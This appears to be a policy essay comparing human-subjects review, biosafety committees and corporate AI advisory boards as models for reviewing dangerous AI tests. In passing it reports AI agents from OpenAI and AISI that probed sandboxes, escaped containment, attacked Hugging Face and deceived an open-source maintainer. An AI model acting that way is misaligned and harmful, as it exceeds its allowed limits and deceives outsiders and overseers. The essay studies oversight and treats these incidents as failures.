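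Some critics reject the calculation. First Things' *human subjects research ethics protections should not be dilluted* (2011) replied to Whitney and Schneider that people have considered protecting subjects more important than speed ever since Nuremberg. That is a good reason not to experiment on people without their consent, however many lives that might save, but a poor defense of the 15,000 pages, since they protected nobody.

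### What does review prevent?

The calculation also leaves out deaths and injuries that review prevented. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, found 43 studies of American boards. The studies described how boards were organized, how long they took and how much they disagreed, but didn't establish whether review made participants safer.

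Twelve years later, Congress's audit agency, GAO, came to much the same conclusion. Its *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither OHRP nor the Food and Drug Administration had ever assessed how well boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending it since 1998. Such an assessment is difficult partly because a board shares the job with the investigator, the sponsor and the hospital, so nobody can easily tell whose care prevented an injury. Officials revising the Common Rule considered a national database of medical problems during research, which might have allowed comparisons between boards, but they dropped it after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid.

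GAO suggested indirect tests, such as auditing meetings or sending boards made-up protocols to see whether they notice the problems. Its own investigators had done something similar before 2009, and one of the three independent boards they contacted approved a study of a fictitious medical device. GAO asked the health department to examine such measures and adopt suitable ones. The department consulted advisers and held public meetings but adopted no new measure. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented.

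A study can have serious faults even after review boards approve it. Boards at more than 20 hospitals approved SUPPORT, a trial that compared oxygen levels for about 1,300 very premature babies. Whitney complained in 2012 that delays to the trial had left doctors knowing less about how to prevent blindness and death in such babies. The following year, OHRP criticized the consent forms for failing to explain those risks to parents. Many researchers and ethicists rejected that criticism. If OHRP was right, though, all of those boards had missed a serious fault in the document that boards examine most closely.

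Boards also can't see what happens after they approve a plan. The Institute for Progress describes the death of Nicole Wan, who accidentally received a lethal dose of a local anesthetic in a 1996 study at the University of Rochester. A better protocol might have set a stricter limit, but whoever gave the drug would still have had to follow it.

Deterrence is probably the most important effect that these studies can't measure. Researchers who know that a board will read their plan may drop or fix a dangerous idea before they submit it. Suppose there would be ten dangerous plans without review, the prospect of review leads researchers to drop or fix eight, and the board stops one of the other two. A study of submitted protocols would count only one dangerous plan prevented, when review prevented nine. But responsible researchers might have fixed all eight without review, and a study of submitted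 protocols couldn't distinguish the two cases.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing early drafts with the submitted versions, or by studying fields before and after review became compulsory. Approval times similarly leave out the harmless studies that researchers never propose because review would be too much trouble.

### Schneider's case for abolition

In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), Schneider calls for an end to the whole review system, because research seldom hurts its subjects and boards do more damage by delaying, distorting and discouraging useful work. Schneider thinks better members or more training would not help much, because the task is badly designed. Boards must judge every study in advance using vague principles, often in private, and researchers have little chance to appeal. Schneider also considers review a form of censorship, since much research consists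 of asking questions and publishing the answers. Without boards, Schneider argues, people would still be protected by lawsuits, professional discipline and the other rules that govern medicine.

Whitney is less radical. According to a review of Whitney's later book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands. Whitney mostly blames regulators, lawyers, politicians and hospital administrators, and sees board members as caught up in a system they didn't create. Both totals are uncertain, since the larger depends on how many delayed trials would have succeeded and the smaller on how many abuses would have happened without the stricter system.

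Lawsuits are a weak substitute for review if victims don't know anyone has experimented on them. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment and at least two victims of Anthropic's cyber tests did not know at the time. A lawsuit also can't restore a life or make leaked data secret again, although the prospect of damages may make an organization more careful.

Schneider's argument is much more convincing for surveys and observational studies, where boards have demanded a great deal and the worst outcome is usually mild. The evidence supports narrowing review of those studies. It doesn't support abolishing review of experiments that could kill people, because review could prevent many deaths without any existing study detecting the effect. Defenders of review also have no measurements proving that it prevents those deaths.

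### Exemptions, outside boards and AI assistants

Exemptions save the most time when researchers can apply them without asking the review board. The University of Michigan accepts some "self-determinations", which never reach the board and so don't appear in its approval times. But researchers who misunderstand a risk will also misclassify it, as the Linux team might have done.

The Institute for Progress proposes making IRBs compete by letting federally funded researchers choose any qualified outside board, whose ethical judgment their university would have to accept. Universities could no longer pay for boards out of general overhead, so researchers would see each board's price and could weigh it against its speed. The think tank describes a rare-disease study using stored samples that took two and a half years to get approval. An independent board that later saw an anonymous description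 said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the decision would have taken about a week and cost $1,105.

The comparison behind the proposal is fairly weak because it sets one independent board's published review times beside those of a single Veterans Affairs hospital from 2009 to 2011, and the two may have reviewed different kinds of studies. Researchers might pick a lenient board, but the Institute for Progress points to shared federal rules, accreditation and spot checks as safeguards. Its better argument is that a board that sees hundreds of similar trials learns their common problems, though no outside board yet has that much experience with dangerous AI tests.

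AI could also take over some of the preparation. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) propose training language models on a board's past decisions, its local policies and the regulations. Such a model could find how the board handled similar cases. It could also check an application for missing documents and contradictions before a person reads it, which would address a common cause of delay, since incomplete applications go back and forth between researchers and staff. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

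Porsdam Mann and colleagues present a proposal and call for pilot studies. They cite an early trial in which four language models each found several ethical issues in seven case studies but missed important ones. Models have improved much since then, although judgment remains a weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also worry that members will think less carefully if they believe a model has already done the work. Members could limit this by writing down their own concerns before they see the model's.

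### A 60-day review when AI doubles every 3.6 months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

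At that pace, growth over *t* months is a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6), which is about 1.5 for a 60-day review and about 10 for a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated a slower doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023, so the result is worth checking at that pace too.

| Time since the plan was written | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 131 days |
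|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 1.08 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 7 times |

Suppose a company asks a board to approve a break-in test when the best model can handle 27-hour tasks. If the board takes 60 days, the best model can handle tasks of about 39 hours by the time it decides. By the yearly renewal, the figure is about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even at the slower pace, the renewal would concern a very different kind of agent.

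The model named in the plan stays the same while the board reviews it, but problems arise if the company substitutes a newer one, as it will usually want to do. Time horizon also doesn't measure danger, since a model that can work for ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as likely to escape. The pace of improvement may also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

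A deadline of about two weeks would keep a decision reasonably current. Time the board spends waiting for the researchers to answer should not count toward it. Missing the deadline should not count as approving a test that could harm outsiders, because an overworked board would then approve plans it had not read.

Even a two-week review is too long for tests that a company repeats every week. A standing approval could let these tests start at once under fixed conditions, which should not depend on the model being weak. A judgment that the agent is unlikely to find a way out of its sandbox may no longer hold a few months later, when the model is stronger. Having an engineer confirm on the day of the test that the sandbox has no outside connection would still be useful with a stronger model, though no check will find every weakness.

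A standing approval also needs to expire. If expiry depended on date alone, it would have to come about every two months to keep growth below 1.5 times, which would create a lot of paperwork when nothing had changed. A better trigger, as with AISI's outdated risk judgment, is the use of a stronger model, or of the same model with much more time or computing power.

This trigger is awkward to apply because the company may have to run a capability evaluation to find out whether the new model is stronger. The approval could allow a first round of tests in a fully sealed environment, and the results would determine whether the old conditions still apply. Otherwise the company might wait two months for permission to test a model its employees were already using.

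## Who sits on the boards that review dangerous biology?

While an ethics committee protects the people a researcher studies, a biosafety committee has to consider everyone else, including the technician at the next bench, the families who live near the laboratory, and anyone a microbe could infect if it got out. In that respect, biosafety review is a closer model for the AI tests that went wrong in 2026, which had no human subjects but affected people who knew nothing about them. Since the 1970s, the groups judging dangerous biology in the United States have included the scientists themselves, a panel of city residents, local committees with two seats for outsiders, and a federal panel whose members the government did not name.

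### From Asilomar to a committee of 25

By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each type of experiment, and that nobody should attempt the most dangerous ones yet.

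The scientists at Asilomar understood the hazards better than anyone, and some had paused their own research. They were also the ones who wanted to resume it. A few lawyers and reporters attended, but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

NIH turned the Asilomar approach into guidelines in June 1976, with help from its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC. The committee's first members were scientists. The government gradually added outsiders, and at the end of 1978 it enlarged the committee to 25 seats, with about a third reserved for people from law, ethics and other fields outside the laboratory.

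The 1976 guidelines included no clear procedure for revision, so early proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to break it. NIH loosened the rules quickly in the early 1980s, once experience suggested that most of the work was safe. The episode probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

The RAC later concentrated on gene therapy and slowly lost its power. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the agency proposed in July 1996 to abolish the committee and leave approval to the Food and Drug Administration, which had the legal authority. According to a later Federal Register notice, NIH heard from the public and then proposed in November to keep the RAC as a 15-member forum for discussing novel experiments, without the power to approve individual ones. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials to streamline oversight and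 avoid duplicate reporting.

Ethics review of the social sciences kept expanding despite little evidence that interviews caused much harm. The RAC reviewed less as evidence came in, perhaps because NIH could rewrite its own guidelines, whereas more than a dozen departments and agencies share the Common Rule, which governs ethics review. A board for AI would also need rules that somebody can quickly tighten or loosen.

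### Cambridge asks its residents

In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and some of its professors objected. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines, and another on 7 July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest levels. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

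The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board rather than try to settle the scientific dispute itself. Sullivan announced nine laypeople who had "participated in Cambridge life" and gave them two months, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. Later accounts give the number as seven or eight. According to Cambridge Day, the members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development, and none had experience in biology research.

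The board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing scientists argue for and against the research. Its members agreed that the work could go ahead in P3 laboratories, with conditions. Cambridge's rules went further than NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, the universities had to include laboratory technicians on their biohazard committees and train workers in safety. Technicians handle the cultures every day and would probably be among the first people infected, which is a good reason to include them.

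Scientists on both sides praised the board and its chairman, Daniel Hayes. According to the Harvard Crimson, they included George Wald, a Nobel laureate who had opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department. The rules didn't drive the field away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

Lay members of hospital boards often say little and concentrate on the consent form. The Cambridge board probably did better because it had no specialists for the others to defer to, so the scientists had to keep explaining until ordinary residents understood. It also had months to answer one question, while a hospital board may have to review many unrelated studies in an afternoon.

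The board's success is hard to measure. Praise from scientists is weak evidence because the board let most of them do what they wanted. Cambridge Day notes that supporters of the research had both the better data and the more polished argument, so the case can't show whether a lay panel would reject a polished argument for something dangerous. The board also took twice as long as Sullivan had allowed.

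A panel reviewing AI research would have more trouble hearing both sides. Wald worked at Harvard and could read the same papers as the laboratory's supporters. Few outsiders can examine a company's unreleased model, so a panel of residents might hear only from the company unless independent evaluators could examine the model too.

The board ruled on a whole category of research and left individual experiments to others. The city then set up a separate Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the work. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that three members of the original board recommended a broad review of the research to their successors. This division of labor suits laypeople fairly well, because they can decide whether a city should accept a certain kind of risk without checking every protocol.

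### A committee at every institution

Individual experiments now go to an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at the university or company where the research takes place. NIH requires one wherever it funds research with recombinant or synthetic DNA. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan 2019), a proposal based partly on biosafety committees, reports that there were 1,362 registered IBCs in September 2019, compared with 11,913 institutional review boards (IRBs).

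The University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership* quotes the rule that an IBC must have at least five members, who together must understand the technology and be able to identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must "represent the interest of the surrounding community" in health and environmental protection. An IRB needs only one unaffiliated member, and the Common Rule does not say whom that person represents.

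Some of the other seats depend on the type of research. Under the NIH guidelines, an institution that does recombinant research at either of the two highest containment levels must appoint a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee. Certain experiments on plants require a member who knows how to contain plant pathogens, and experiments on animals have a similar requirement. If AI boards copied these rules, a company could not run a cyber test until its board had a voting member who understood networks.

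The containment levels run from 1 to 4. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory with basic precautions. Level 2 adds protection against microbes that cause mostly treatable disease. Level 3 is for serious infections that can spread through the air, and its laboratories have controlled airflow and restricted entry. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and people there work in full-body suits or handle the virus only inside sealed cabinets. More hazardous work also generally gets more review.

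| Experiment | Review under the current NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA that cannot copy itself, permanently alter a cell or produce a potent toxin | None |
| Low-risk work that is safe at level 1 | The researcher notifies the IBC on starting, and the IBC reviews the work afterwards |
| Modified influenza viruses, or more than 10 liters of culture | The IBC must approve first |
| Genes for toxins that kill at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight | Both NIH and the IBC must approve first |

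The guidelines also specify what evidence a committee should look for. If a researcher wants to work at level 2 instead of level 3 with a virus that contains a few genes from a dangerous strain of bird flu, the committee should consider whether the virus reproduces less and causes milder disease than the original strain in at least two kinds of animal, such as ferrets and mice. Its members still have to use their judgment, but they can base it on measurements. AISI had no evidence this definite when it judged the risk of giving its agents internet access.

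### Do biosafety committees work?

Nobody seems to have measured whether institutional biosafety committees prevent accidents, and until recently outsiders had little chance of finding out. The committees have had to post their meeting minutes online only since June 2025, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. NIH began publishing the committees' rosters around the same time. Members of the public generally have to file a freedom of information request to read an accident report.

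Some institutions have concealed accidents, so committees at other institutions couldn't learn from them. In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university did not report the infection to federal officials until the following year, after a watchdog group asked for its records.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) provides indirect evidence about review inside the health department. It found that the department's agencies generally followed accepted principles for assessing risk. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that the agency had never refused funding or approval for a pathogen project because of its risks. That doesn't necessarily mean review is weak, since committees at the agencies can withhold approval until researchers fix the problems. Stark found a similar pattern at IRBs, which mostly influence research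 by setting conditions for approval.

NIH's plan to replace the guidelines suggests that it thinks they cover too little. It published a draft policy in August 2026 and accepted comments until 19 October. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the draft would cover all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause disease in people. A wild virus can be more dangerous than a harmless bacterium with an added gene, but the current guidelines apply only to the modified organism.

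The draft would let one member or a small group approve some low-risk experiments, which NIH (2026) does not currently allow. Institutions would have to post every incident report online. They would also have to tell NIH about certain serious incidents within 24 hours, according to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, and a new national center would collect and analyze data on accidents and near misses. Institutions could report near misses confidentially, and NIH would not punish them if nothing escaped and nobody fell ill. OpenAI had several near misses in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a shared record of such events might have warned AISI and Anthropic as well.

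### A federal panel that saw four projects

Some experiments are too dangerous to leave to a local committee. In 2012 two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Research that gives an organism a new or stronger trait is called gain-of-function research. GAO found broad agreement that such studies had advanced knowledge of how viruses spread, but the eight experts it interviewed were evenly split on whether the studies had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

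The government paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and replaced the pause with a review process in 2017. Under that process, agencies in the health department had to refer a proposal to a department-level panel if they reasonably anticipated that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic (GAO, *Public Health Preparedness*, 2023).

By July 2025 NIH had referred just four projects to the panel. The researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. During much of that period NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving microbes and toxins subject to separate rules on research open to misuse. Most of those probably didn't meet the panel's much narrower definition, so four may have been the right number. But the panel could judge only what the funding agency chose to send.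 In 2023 GAO had urged the department to define its terms more clearly so that agencies would identify such projects consistently.

The public did not know who was on the panel. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, the only outsiders who knew were the government's biosecurity advisers and a few members of Congress. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this research, but GAO made a milder version of the same complaint in 2023, when it recommended that the department publish information about the panel's composition and expertise. The department had not done so by December 2025. Secrecy may protect members from threats or lobbying, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the members have the right knowledge or a stake in the result.

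### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. According to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an odd main target for a rule about the most dangerous research.

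The new policy came more than a year later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe easier to transmit, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that might lead to one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a single independent panel, which must conclude that the ban does not cover it.

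The policy requires the panel to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Members must be officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, law enforcement, cybersecurity and ethics. The panel must report publicly every year and may audit up to a quarter of the cases that researchers declared to be of no concern. These audits partly address the long-standing problem that review panels see only the cases others send them.

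Ordinary citizens have no guaranteed seat on the panel or on the local groups that assess a project first. These groups need at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and the policy encourages but does not require institutions to add people from the community. A group assessing a potential pandemic virus therefore need not have any community representatives, although an IBC reviewing a modified lab mouse must have two. Secret or sensitive information may be part of the reason, though community representatives could sign the nondisclosure agreements the policy already provides for.

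Even some people who wanted stricter control dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for tighter oversight, told the publication behind the Chinese account that the policy might be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than ban research that helps detect and treat illness.

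The policy has little record to judge yet. It set deadlines of mid-October 2026 for establishing the panel and mid-January 2027 for the local groups. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the funding agencies have issued their guidance and the new review process exists. The panel should normally decide within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, but 90 days would be too slow for most AI tests.

Two details of the policy are especially relevant to AI. The harms that reviewers must consider can include an "information hazard", so reviewers may weigh what somebody else could do with the results, which IRBs have to leave out. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves foreign entities of concern. A researcher may therefore use an AI model to design a more infectious virus, as long as the proposal doesn't include plans to make it. Instead of banning such work,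 the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### How far does the comparison hold?

Biosafety committees deal with physical things. An inspector can look in the freezer, test the airflow and count the vials. A model is a file that anyone with access can copy in minutes, and its successor may arrive before the committee's next meeting. Unlike microbes, AI agents can also search for a way out. OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses in their sandbox and found them, so containment for AI has to withstand active attempts to get past it more than accidental leaks. Some physical checks are still useful, because a model has to run on computers and an engineer can check what those computers are connected to.

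AI has no agreed containment levels. A level 3 laboratory means much the same thing in Boston and Chicago, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each wrote their own conditions after the incidents of 2026. Shared levels for sandboxes would be fairly easy to write, but assigning models to them would be harder. Biologists can draw on decades of infections, while AI evaluators often have to run the dangerous test to learn what a new model can do. The NIH draft sensibly requires both NIH and the local committee to approve work on a new microbe that nobody has classified. By that standard, every new frontier model would start with the strictest review and move down as evidence accumulated.

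The biggest difference is money. A university that ignores the 2026 policy can lose its current federal grants and go up to five years without new ones for the life sciences. The same threat would work on university laboratories, and AISI depends on public money, but it would hardly affect the leading AI companies, which pay for their own research. Biology has this gap too. The policy states that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* raises a similar problem with the rules for companies and researchers who order synthetic DNA.

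The Cambridge city council used its authority over local laboratories rather than control of grants. Harvard and MIT stopped their experiments while a review board that included a nurse and a clerk deliberated. A legislature could likewise make AI companies pause tests during a review, though a company could move a test to computers in another city much more easily than Harvard could have moved a laboratory.

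The idea of a surrounding community is harder to apply to AI. An escaped microbe would probably infect people nearby first, so giving two seats to local residents makes sense. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's neighbor in any relevant sense, and the open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent deceived could have lived anywhere. A San Francisco resident would bring an outside perspective to an AI company's board but would be no more exposed to an escaped agent than someone in Nairobi. The people most exposed are those who run the websites, hospitals and shared software that an agent could reach.

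## How have review bodies for AI worked so far?

Universities, conferences and companies created nearly all the bodies that have reviewed AI work so far, and few of these bodies had a basis in law. The creators decided who would sit on each body, what it would see and whether its decisions were binding. Some of these bodies changed projects, but Google dissolved one before it met, and another lost most of its members at once.

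### Stanford's panel could hold up the money

At Stanford University, most AI research never goes to the institutional review board (IRB), because it studies algorithms rather than people. In 2020 a group of faculty members started the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to fill part of the gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write in *ESR* that they drew on an ethics program Microsoft's research division set up in 2013. They also wanted to reach every applicant, because voluntary checklists and advice sessions attract mainly researchers who already care about ethics. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which funds AI research, agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review.

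Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal describing the project's most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. The statement also sets out the principles the team will follow to reduce those risks and how the design applies them. For example, a team building an AI system to keep students from dropping out might realize that the system could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could then bring in someone who studies education for marginalized communities and test whether the system works equally well for different groups.

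The institute judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund. The panel can raise further risks, suggest collaborators, or discuss the project with the researchers, but it doesn't expect them to remove every possible harm. After the discussion, the panel sends its recommendation to the institute.

The panel's members were all faculty, from anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management science and engineering, medicine, philosophy, political science and sociology. Some could explain the technology and others studied its effects, but a patient or a schoolteacher could influence a project only if the researchers or the panel thought to consult one.

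In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent 16 back to the researchers at least once: all six large proposals and 29 percent of the seed proposals. Its most common concerns about the seed proposals were harm to minority groups, the lack of affected people in the research plan, dual use (the chance that somebody would use the results to do harm) and unrepresentative data. An IRB would have to leave much of this out of its review.

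When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers afterwards, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to submit future projects to it. More researchers reported an influence than had their proposals sent back, so if the respondents were typical, writing the statement must have changed some projects before the panel read them. In interviews, researchers asked for more structure to help them think through the risks, although researchers more often complain that ethics paperwork is excessive.

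These answers are encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers depended on the institute for money and may have been polite about its requirements, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding program. A researcher's opinion also can't show whether the finished project did less harm.

The panel could recommend that the institute refuse a grant if the discussion failed, but the institute insisted on making the final decision. Researchers still had a strong reason to answer the panel's questions. The Zurich committee, by contrast, gave sensible advice about the Reddit experiment but had no power over the team, which disregarded it.

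Other funders ask about the effects of research but put little pressure on applicants to admit possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the US National Science Foundation judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", but that funders' wording tends to emphasize benefits to the public. Applicants competing for money have little reason to mention dangers. Stanford partly avoids this problem because its panel asks about risks after the institute has decided that it likes the proposal.

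Stanford later extended the process to grants outside AI, including projects supported by Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems. The process only reaches researchers who need grant money, so a team with its own funds never goes before the panel. The leading AI companies have far more money than any university grant could offer. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that a company could require a similar review before giving its researchers something they do need, such as permission to hire staff or interns.

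### Conferences see only finished work

Researchers also need to publish, and AI conferences have used that to make them think about ethics. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS accepted several papers that year on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023, the organizers of ICLR, another leading conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged.

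The reviewers at these conferences are mostly AI researchers, so they can usually follow the methods. Ethics reviewers see a paper only if an ordinary reviewer notices a problem and flags it. A conference can keep a paper out of its own program, but researchers can still post the rejected paper online right away.

These reviewers, like the ethics committees at security conferences, start work after the experiment is over, when a paper describing a dangerous method may already have circulated for months. Conferences also have no influence over tests that a company never plans to publish, and such tests made up most of the work that went wrong in 2026.

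Conference review might still change what researchers do in later projects, but few people have checked. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* notes that earlier studies looked at single rounds of review, or at ethical practice in general, and did not test whether ethics reviews shape research.

### What companies let their boards decide

The arrangements at six company bodies vary widely. Meta's board mostly judges social media posts, but it has the longest record of any outside body that a technology company has promised to obey.

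| Body | Who sat on it | What reached it | Could it overrule management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council, 2019 | Eight outsiders picked by Google | Nothing, since it never met | No |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Outside experts on technology, law, policing and civil rights | Products and trials that Axon chose to discuss | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 | Outside lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians | Users' appeals and questions from Meta | On individual posts, but not on general policy |
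| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from 2023 | Outsiders with no shares in the company | The choice of some directors, and notice of certain major decisions | Only through the directors it appoints |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, from 2023 | OpenAI staff | Evidence about models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, from 2024 | Board directors | Safety assessments of major models | Yes, it can delay a release |

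None of these companies set up its review body mainly to approve experiments. Axon's board came closest, because it voted on a field trial before the trial began.

### Google and Axon lose their advisers

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year and discuss problems such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members included a behavioral economist, a mathematician, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and the head of a drone company.

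Google also chose Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her opposition to legal protections for transgender people. The economist Alessandro Acquisti declined to serve. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it could not function as the company had wanted.

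Google presumably wanted a range of political opinion, and a council that included only people its employees liked would have struggled to represent the wider public. But Google had picked the members privately, without explaining whom each was supposed to represent. When employees objected to one of them, the company had no procedure to point to and no earlier work by the council to defend. Because the council never gave any advice, the episode provides little evidence about whether outside advice is useful.

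Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had more success at first with the board it set up in 2018. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with some groups than others. Axon could have ignored the advice, but it agreed not to sell the technology, which meant giving up sales or at least delaying them.

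The arrangement broke down over drones armed with Tasers. Axon had asked the board about a small trial of the drones by police, and in May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against it. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger project to put armed drones in schools, although board members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Nine of the 12 members then resigned, and Axon paused the project.

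The board had no power to stop the drones, but its members probably helped to stop them by resigning publicly. Members can use this tactic only once, and it depends on them knowing what the company is planning and feeling free to talk about it. That would be harder at an AI developer that binds its advisers to secrecy about unreleased models.

Axon eventually stopped following the board's advice on face recognition too. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list. Axon described the trial as early research. The technology had improved since 2019, so the advice may have been out of date, but the people who gave it were no longer on the board to reconsider it.

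### Meta obeys its board on single posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board more independence. The company chose four co-chairs and worked with them to pick the rest of the first members, who took their seats in 2020. The board then took over the search for new members. A trust pays all the members, so Meta can't cut off someone's salary after a decision it dislikes.

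Meta must follow the Oversight Board's ruling on whether a post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's broader recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. In the best-known case, in 2021, the board reviewed Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump over posts about the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not allow an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set the suspension at two years.

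The board can hear only a tiny share of the disputes. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the board had decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. It therefore tries to pick cases that raise wider problems and attaches recommendations to its decisions. By its fifth anniversary, in December 2025, it had made more than 300 recommendations and counted about three-quarters of them as carried out or in progress. The board's own tally gives a change to the wording of a rule the same weight as a change that affects millions of posts.

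Meta has also left the board out of important matters. When it referred the Trump case, it did not mention its cross-check program, which shielded many prominent users from normal enforcement. The board learned how large the program was after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it, and complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming. In January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It had kept its promise to obey the board's rulings on posts, but the rules it changed decide what happens to most posts. The board later criticized Meta for making the changes hastily.

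The board may not last, because Meta can decline to give it more money. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and can't easily take that money back, but a board with a large staff eventually needs more. In 2024 its administrators told employees to expect job cuts.

The contrast between posts and policy is the most useful part of this record for AI experiments. A company can easily obey an outside body on one post, since a mistaken ruling does it little harm. Stopping a test of its best model could put it weeks behind competitors, so Meta's obedience on posts is not good evidence that an AI developer would accept the same arrangement for experiments.

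### Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's committees

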